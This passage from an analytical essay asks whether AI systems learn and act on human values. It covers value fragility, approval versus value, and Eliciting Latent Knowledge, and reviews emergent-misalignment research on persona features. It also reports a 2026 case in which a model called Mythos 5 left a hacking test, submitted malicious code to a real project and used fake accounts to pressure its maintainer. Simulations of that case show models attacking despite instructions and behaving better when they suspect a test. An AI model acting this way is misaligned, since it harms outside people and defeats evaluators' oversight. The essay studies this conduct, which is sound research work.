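Yudkowsky contrasts this with factual reasoning, where a few principles apply to many problems. Evolution selected people for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same abilities later allowed them to discover general relativity. He thinks values have no such simple core, so a machine that behaves well on three kinds of problem may fail on a fourth. If he is right, compression pressure won't lead learners to the same ethics, even though it leads them to the same physics.

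His counting argument for this view is weaker. He notes that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes (the true share is below one in $10^{23}$). But the argument applies only to strings chosen at random. Photographs of dogs compress well even though almost all possible images are incompressible noise.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that losing a single value could ruin the future. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one ideal experience forever. Another might enjoy the feeling of making discoveries without caring whether they were real.

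How fragile values are depends on how they combine. Suppose people value ten things equally, and a machine divides a fixed budget evenly among the nine it knows about. If the total value is the product of the ten amounts, the result is worth nothing. If it is the sum of their square roots, so that each has diminishing returns, the machine still achieves 95% of the best possible total. Yudkowsky's argument works only if at least a few human values behave like factors in a product. That is plausible for consciousness, because many people would see no value in a universe that nobody experienced, but it is less obvious for adventure.

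None of this shows that a model trained on human data would lack a concept of human values. Yudkowsky defines complexity for a machine that must act well without learning anything more from people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that someone could in principle direct a machine at whatever people are trying to achieve, without listing every desire. Their main objection is that current training methods are far too crude to instil such a goal.

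They also doubt that a rough version of the concept would be enough. An AI that cared a little about free people getting what they want might keep people permanently apart for their own safety, hold them to the moral views of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people. All three are consistent with that description of what it cares about, so the AI would have to draw the concept's boundaries where humans would, even in situations no person has faced.

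### What predicting people requires

A model that has to predict human behaviour needs some account of what people want, while a model of a lifeless planet doesn't need a concept of friendship. Compression can justify even a very complicated account if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. Suppose a description of human wants takes a billion bits and improves the prediction of text by a thousandth of a bit per token. Over ten trillion tokens, it would save ten billion bits, ten times its own length.

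This is a strong reply to the claim that a predictor has little reason to represent anything so intricate, but it doesn't show that the representation will separate values from everything else that affects behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) explains that many sets of values fit the same behaviour. Decision theorists can recover a person's preferences exactly only by assuming far more choices than anyone makes. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, requires a preference between any two ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion such assignments, many of them nonsensical.

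A preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer someone's values from their behaviour, as Demski notes in discussing a result by Stuart Armstrong. Suppose a model explains what someone does by combining a value function $V$ with a method of choosing actions. Maximising $V$ produces exactly the same actions as minimising $-V$, and the two explanations are almost equally short. Armstrong concludes that a learner needs further assumptions about people. People seem to have such assumptions, since they often work out correctly what others want.

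The reversed explanation is less of a problem for representation than it seems, because $V$ can be calculated from $-V$, just as the concept of a dog can be recovered from the concept of everything that is not a dog. Anyone searching the network would still have to find out which sign was right. A model that mapped situations directly to actions, with no value function in between, would be a more serious problem because it might contain nothing that corresponded to $V$.

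Limited evidence would matter less if some values followed from others. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have this generative structure. For example, someone who cares about a dog's health and believes that walks keep dogs healthy will also value walks. A list of basic values, together with the person's beliefs, could then replace an endless list of outcomes. This would make values more compressible, but Yudkowsky's view could still be correct if the list of basic values is long.

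### Approval and value

Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answers or outcomes are better. *The pointers problem distilled* warns that a system trained this way optimises people's estimates of their values, so any suffering they can't see counts as acceptable. Approval and value agree in most ordinary cases, but searching for the option with the highest approval also means searching for the exceptions. Suppose people judge 990 of 1,000 plans correctly, and the other ten look better than all the rest but are worthless. A machine that picks the plan with the highest approval will pick one of those ten.

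In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes one way training might still succeed. If a model already has a simple concept of human values, that concept may be the easiest way to predict people's judgements. The judgements must be good enough to single out the right concept but too noisy to reveal exactly how people err. Wentworth concedes that there may be no data that meets both conditions.

Code lengths give a rough idea of how wide the window could be. Suppose a model has a million concepts, and people's approval matches real value 99% of the time. Choosing one concept takes about 20 bits, so a few dozen judgements might be enough to find "value". A model that uses this concept to predict approval still needs about 0.08 bits per judgement to record the errors. If a rule that predicts the errors takes 10,000 bits, learning it saves space only after about 124,000 judgements, and until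 then the shortest explanation of the data uses "value".

But the window almost disappears if the model already has a concept of approval. A language model probably does, because people write constantly about praise, blame and reputation. The two concepts are then equally easy to select, but "approval" makes no errors, so after 100 judgements the data would favour it by more than 250 to 1. A good predictor of people needs both concepts, so better representation doesn't determine which one training will select.

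### Whether evaluative concepts have a descriptive pattern

Philosophers also dispute whether words such as "cruel" follow any pattern describable in neutral terms. John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that they need not. Two acts that are alike in every descriptive respect must be equally cruel, but all cruel acts may have nothing in common except their cruelty. A painful truth, for example, may be kind to one person and cruel to another. McDowell thought that an outsider who couldn't enter into a community's concerns might be unable to apply its evaluative words to new cases, even after studying many examples.

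Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If the examples had no descriptive pattern in common, people would have nothing to learn from them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith concluded that a pattern must exist, even if nobody can state it.

This dispute is about whether value judgments can be compressed. Suppose someone describes 1,000 acts in neutral terms and records whether each is cruel, and half are. If the labels follow no pattern, the shortest record takes about 1,000 bits, and the first 900 labels don't help anyone guess the rest. Two people who had learned from those 900 would agree on all 20 new cases only about once in a million times. People agree much more often than that, so there must be some pattern that allows a shorter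 record.

However, the pattern may lie in the people rather than the acts. Human beings are finite physical systems, so a description of a human judge is also a finite rule for sorting acts:

$$K(\text{verdicts}\mid\text{acts}) \le K(\text{judge}) + \text{constant}$$

A description of the judge is shorter than a list of the judge's verdicts on which acts are cruel, if the list is long enough. McDowell's view therefore can't require that cruelty be incompressible in an absolute sense, but it can require that no rule much shorter than a description of human sensibility will reproduce the verdicts. The speed at which infants learn words raises the same issue.

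On this reading of McDowell, "cruel" could be a useful concept for modelling human life but useless to a learner that had never encountered people. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give more reason to expect a pattern in the acts themselves, but their argument shows only that one exists. Its description could still be long, and a learner with no interest in cruelty might have no reason to pick it out from countless other patterns.

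### Ontology identification

The best-known statement of the problem of location is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It avoids disputes about values by using a simple question, whether a diamond is still in its vault. A machine guards the diamond and predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan. A thief might replace the diamond with a copy or tamper with a camera so that the video looks normal. The machine's predictor may represent the theft, but people see only the video.

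The report considers training a second system, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can provide correct answers only for cases they understand. Two kinds of reporter would give all those answers:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and reports it in human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

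The two reporters disagree when a theft fools the cameras, which is when people need the answer. The training data can't distinguish between the reporters, just as emeralds examined before time $t$ can't distinguish between green and grue.

Ontology identification is the task of matching the predictor's concepts to human ones. An obvious approach is to prefer the simplest reporter, but whether this works depends on convergence. Suppose a human simulator takes a million bits to describe. If the predictor stores "diamond" along a single direction, a direct translator might take only 1,000 bits, and a preference for simplicity would select it. If the predictor represents only atoms, or divides up the world in a way unfamiliar to people, the translator might take ten million bits, and the same preference would select the simulator.

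The report also considers penalizing computing time, since simulating a person's reasoning could be slow, but translating from a very different ontology could be even slower. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they could not assume that the predictor shared human concepts.

A direct translator would not give the machine the goal of protecting the diamond, but it would let people reject any plan that would lose the diamond, as long as they asked whether it would still be there.

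## What language models represent about human values

Language models' representations of human values seem far from the worst case that Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered. The models predict many human moral judgements well, and researchers have found directions in their activations that make their behaviour better or worse.

### Predicting moral judgements

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), models estimated how Americans, on average, judge everyday behaviour in various settings. GPT-4.5 explained 89% of the variation in these averages and GPT-5 explained 91%. Nearly all individuals did worse. But the target was an average opinion, so someone with unusual views could predict it badly even if they knew their own values perfectly.

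Larger models also come closer to people on harder choices. The Moral Machine is an online experiment about whom a driverless car should save when it can't save everyone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with people's preferences in this experiment. The distance $D$ from human preferences shrank with the number of parameters $S$:

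$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model with ten times as many parameters is about a fifth closer to people, and one with roughly a thousand times as many is half as far away. The formula accounts for only half of the variation between models, so factors other than size also matter.

A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ widely from them. Suppose people rate three acts 1, 4 and 7 for acceptability, and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but the model is two points off on two of the acts. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a study with much the same pattern. In its own experiment, five models and a group of people judged whistleblowers. The models reproduced some of the human pattern of judgements, but on a different basis. They described the whistleblowers' motives as kinder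 and less hostile than people did, and in four of the five models, a competitive motive was less closely tied to the judgement of the whistleblower's character than it was for people.

### Disagreement and unfamiliar cases

Language models tend to understate how much people disagree about right and wrong. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) tested models on detailed real-life dilemmas. Their answers agreed with people's when there was a clear consensus, but captured much less of the range of opinion when there wasn't. Prompting the models to consider more values reduced this gap substantially, so they had probably learned more about the disagreement than their usual answers showed.

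Language models also shrink differences between cultures. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people and models stated the morals of the same stories in different languages. Nearly all the models gave more similar answers across languages than people did. Prompts tailored to each language made Gemini 2.5's answers more varied but GPT-4o's less varied. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with opinion surveys country by country. One Gemma model followed local views closely in many countries, while some large Llama models showed no correlation or a negative one. Part of the problem may be where the data comes from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, an early system that learned from 1.75 million moral judgements, most of them by educated Americans.

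Unfamiliar cases are a harder test, because a model may have read the standard ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios that people and models had rated almost identically. The correlation between human and model ratings weakened considerably, though it remained significant for two of the four models. All four are weak by current standards, so newer models may do better. The result still matters because an advanced machine would have to apply its concept of value to situations that nobody has written about.

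### Emergent misalignment

Good predictions don't show how a model stores what it knows. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which linear classifiers could detect moral foundations (basic concerns such as care and fairness) in a model's activations. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses. A 2025 finding is better evidence because it shows one kind of bad conduct leading to others.

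Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance, according to figures quoted in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

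In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the loss of that training can't be the whole cause. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which the model sees no examples of bad behaviour and receives only a score for each answer, which carries very little information. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

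### Whether the broad rule is simpler

A preference for short descriptions would explain this. If each concept again takes about 20 bits to choose, the rule "give bad advice" takes 20 bits to state, while "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else" takes at least 40. If every training example is about medicine, both rules fit equally well and the broad one is shorter. If the examples also included good advice on other subjects, and the broad rule needed one extra bit to encode each of them, the narrow rule would give the shorter total description after about 20 such examples.

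Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tested this idea on real models. They first showed that a model can learn the narrow rule if training also penalises changes in its predictions on other subjects. They then compared the narrow and general solutions by two measures:

- Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given amount of change to the model.
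- Stability is how little the loss rises when someone adds noise to that change.

The general solution did better on both. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text.

Both measures are related to description length. A small change takes fewer bits to describe than a large one at the same precision, and a change that still works with errors ten times as large needs about 3.3 fewer bits per weight. The experiment is therefore the most direct evidence so far that compression pressure favours a broad concept of bad conduct over a narrow one. But the general solution is simple only relative to a model that has already learned from a great deal of text, just as whether "green" or "grue" gives the shorter rule depends on the language the learner starts with.

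In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, using 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during training. None combined equally low training loss with clearly better behavior on other topics. This fits the idea that the narrow solution is hard to reach, though Zhang and colleagues note that all the runs may have ended at the same solution.

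### Persona features

Wang and colleagues also looked for the concept inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and checked which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

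*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Weakening a feature could reduce a misaligned model's rate of such answers to about 1%. Only a fifth of the selected features could cause misalignment, but features chosen at random almost never did.

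Nadaf's experiments suggest that this structure exists before fine-tuning. The model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a few "persona" directions for each of four subjects, and the directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

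However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether they represent a general concept of bad conduct or whatever the model needs to give bad advice at all. Even after the directions were found, three attempts to edit them out of a misaligned model's weights did not remove its tendency to misbehave.

### Rival explanations and failed replications

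In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a general bad persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models behaved worse on prompts closer to their training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. The −0.73 correlation overstates how predictable a single answer is, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model.

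The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment rate even though the content stayed the same. In one model, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced similar misalignment directions, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

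Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, reached a compatible result by measuring behaviour. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds had increased. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect.

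These results still fit a preference for broad rules, since the bad behavior spreads well beyond the subject of the training data. But they are evidence against a single concept of badness that every model shares. It seems more likely that there are several related concepts and that the training data determines which of them a model learns.

The original control experiment also failed to replicate in Nadaf's model. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, while versions trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. The first training step pushed the insecure-code versions slightly harder towards misalignment, but the finished models' answers didn't reflect this difference. Insecure code has only a weak effect on a model of this size, so the failed replication leaves the role of implied intent uncertain.

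Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage* but found that it depended on superficial properties of the data. At first, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to cure a misaligned model and protect it from a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Other reports of quick cures, including Wang and colleagues' success with 200 benign examples, need the same check. Most of this research also relies on language models to grade the answers, and Li and colleagues found that their grader's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.60.

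### Knowing and acting

Misaligned models don't seem to lose their concepts of good conduct. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56% to 46%. They then added an honesty direction they had extracted from the model before fine-tuning, which raised its honesty score to 75–79% and lowered the rate of misaligned answers to 21–24%.

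The difference between having a concept and following it is central to a dispute about older fears of AI. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 counts against part of the case made by Yudkowsky, Soares and their institute. GPT-4 distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones well on ordinary questions, and anyone can get its judgments by asking. A system that does this reliably should be very hard to build if human values are too complex for anyone to specify.

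The usual reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares expected a capable AI to understand human values but doubted that it would care about them. Barnett accepts this, and a note at the top of his essay denies that he is accusing them of expecting AIs not to understand. He claims that specifying human values has turned out to be easier than they thought, which is a separate matter from making an AI pursue them.

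A more serious objection is that a specification good enough for conversation may fail under a powerful search, as human approval does. The prediction results support Barnett on everyday norms, but the weaker results on divisive and reworded cases support his critics, because a powerful search would probably lead to unusual situations. Of the three claims about values, his argument supports the one about representation, gives some support to the one about location because people can question a model, and doesn't settle the one about action.

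A 2026 case shows how far a model's answers and actions can diverge. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model went outside its task, submitted malicious code to a real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

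Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even with 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where their answers described an attack as harmful.

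Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers identified supported the conclusion that would allow the attack to continue.

Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so the gap doesn't prove that the models weighed the harm and disregarded it. A model may use a concept when asked a direct question but not during a long technical task.

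Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 other simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected they were in an alignment test, so their better behavior may not carry over to real work.

### Values learned from human writing

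All these models learned about values from human writing, so their success can't show that a learner without that writing would form the same concepts. The tests of moral prediction also can't separate value from approval, because they rely on the judgements people express.

The evidence from emergent misalignment depends on human writing too. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misalignment and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A broad concept of bad conduct may be simple for a language model because storytellers have already combined cruelty, deceit and ambition in the same characters.

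Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model generated from the same content did. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on human-written answers to chemistry questions, and the most downvoted answers led to more of it than the most upvoted. Both datasets that caused misalignment used a question-and-answer format, which may matter more than who wrote the text.

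A better test would take a model trained on text without villains or moral discussion and fine-tune it on insecure code. If the model then began to mistreat people, it would be hard to attribute the link between bad code and bad conduct to stories about villains.
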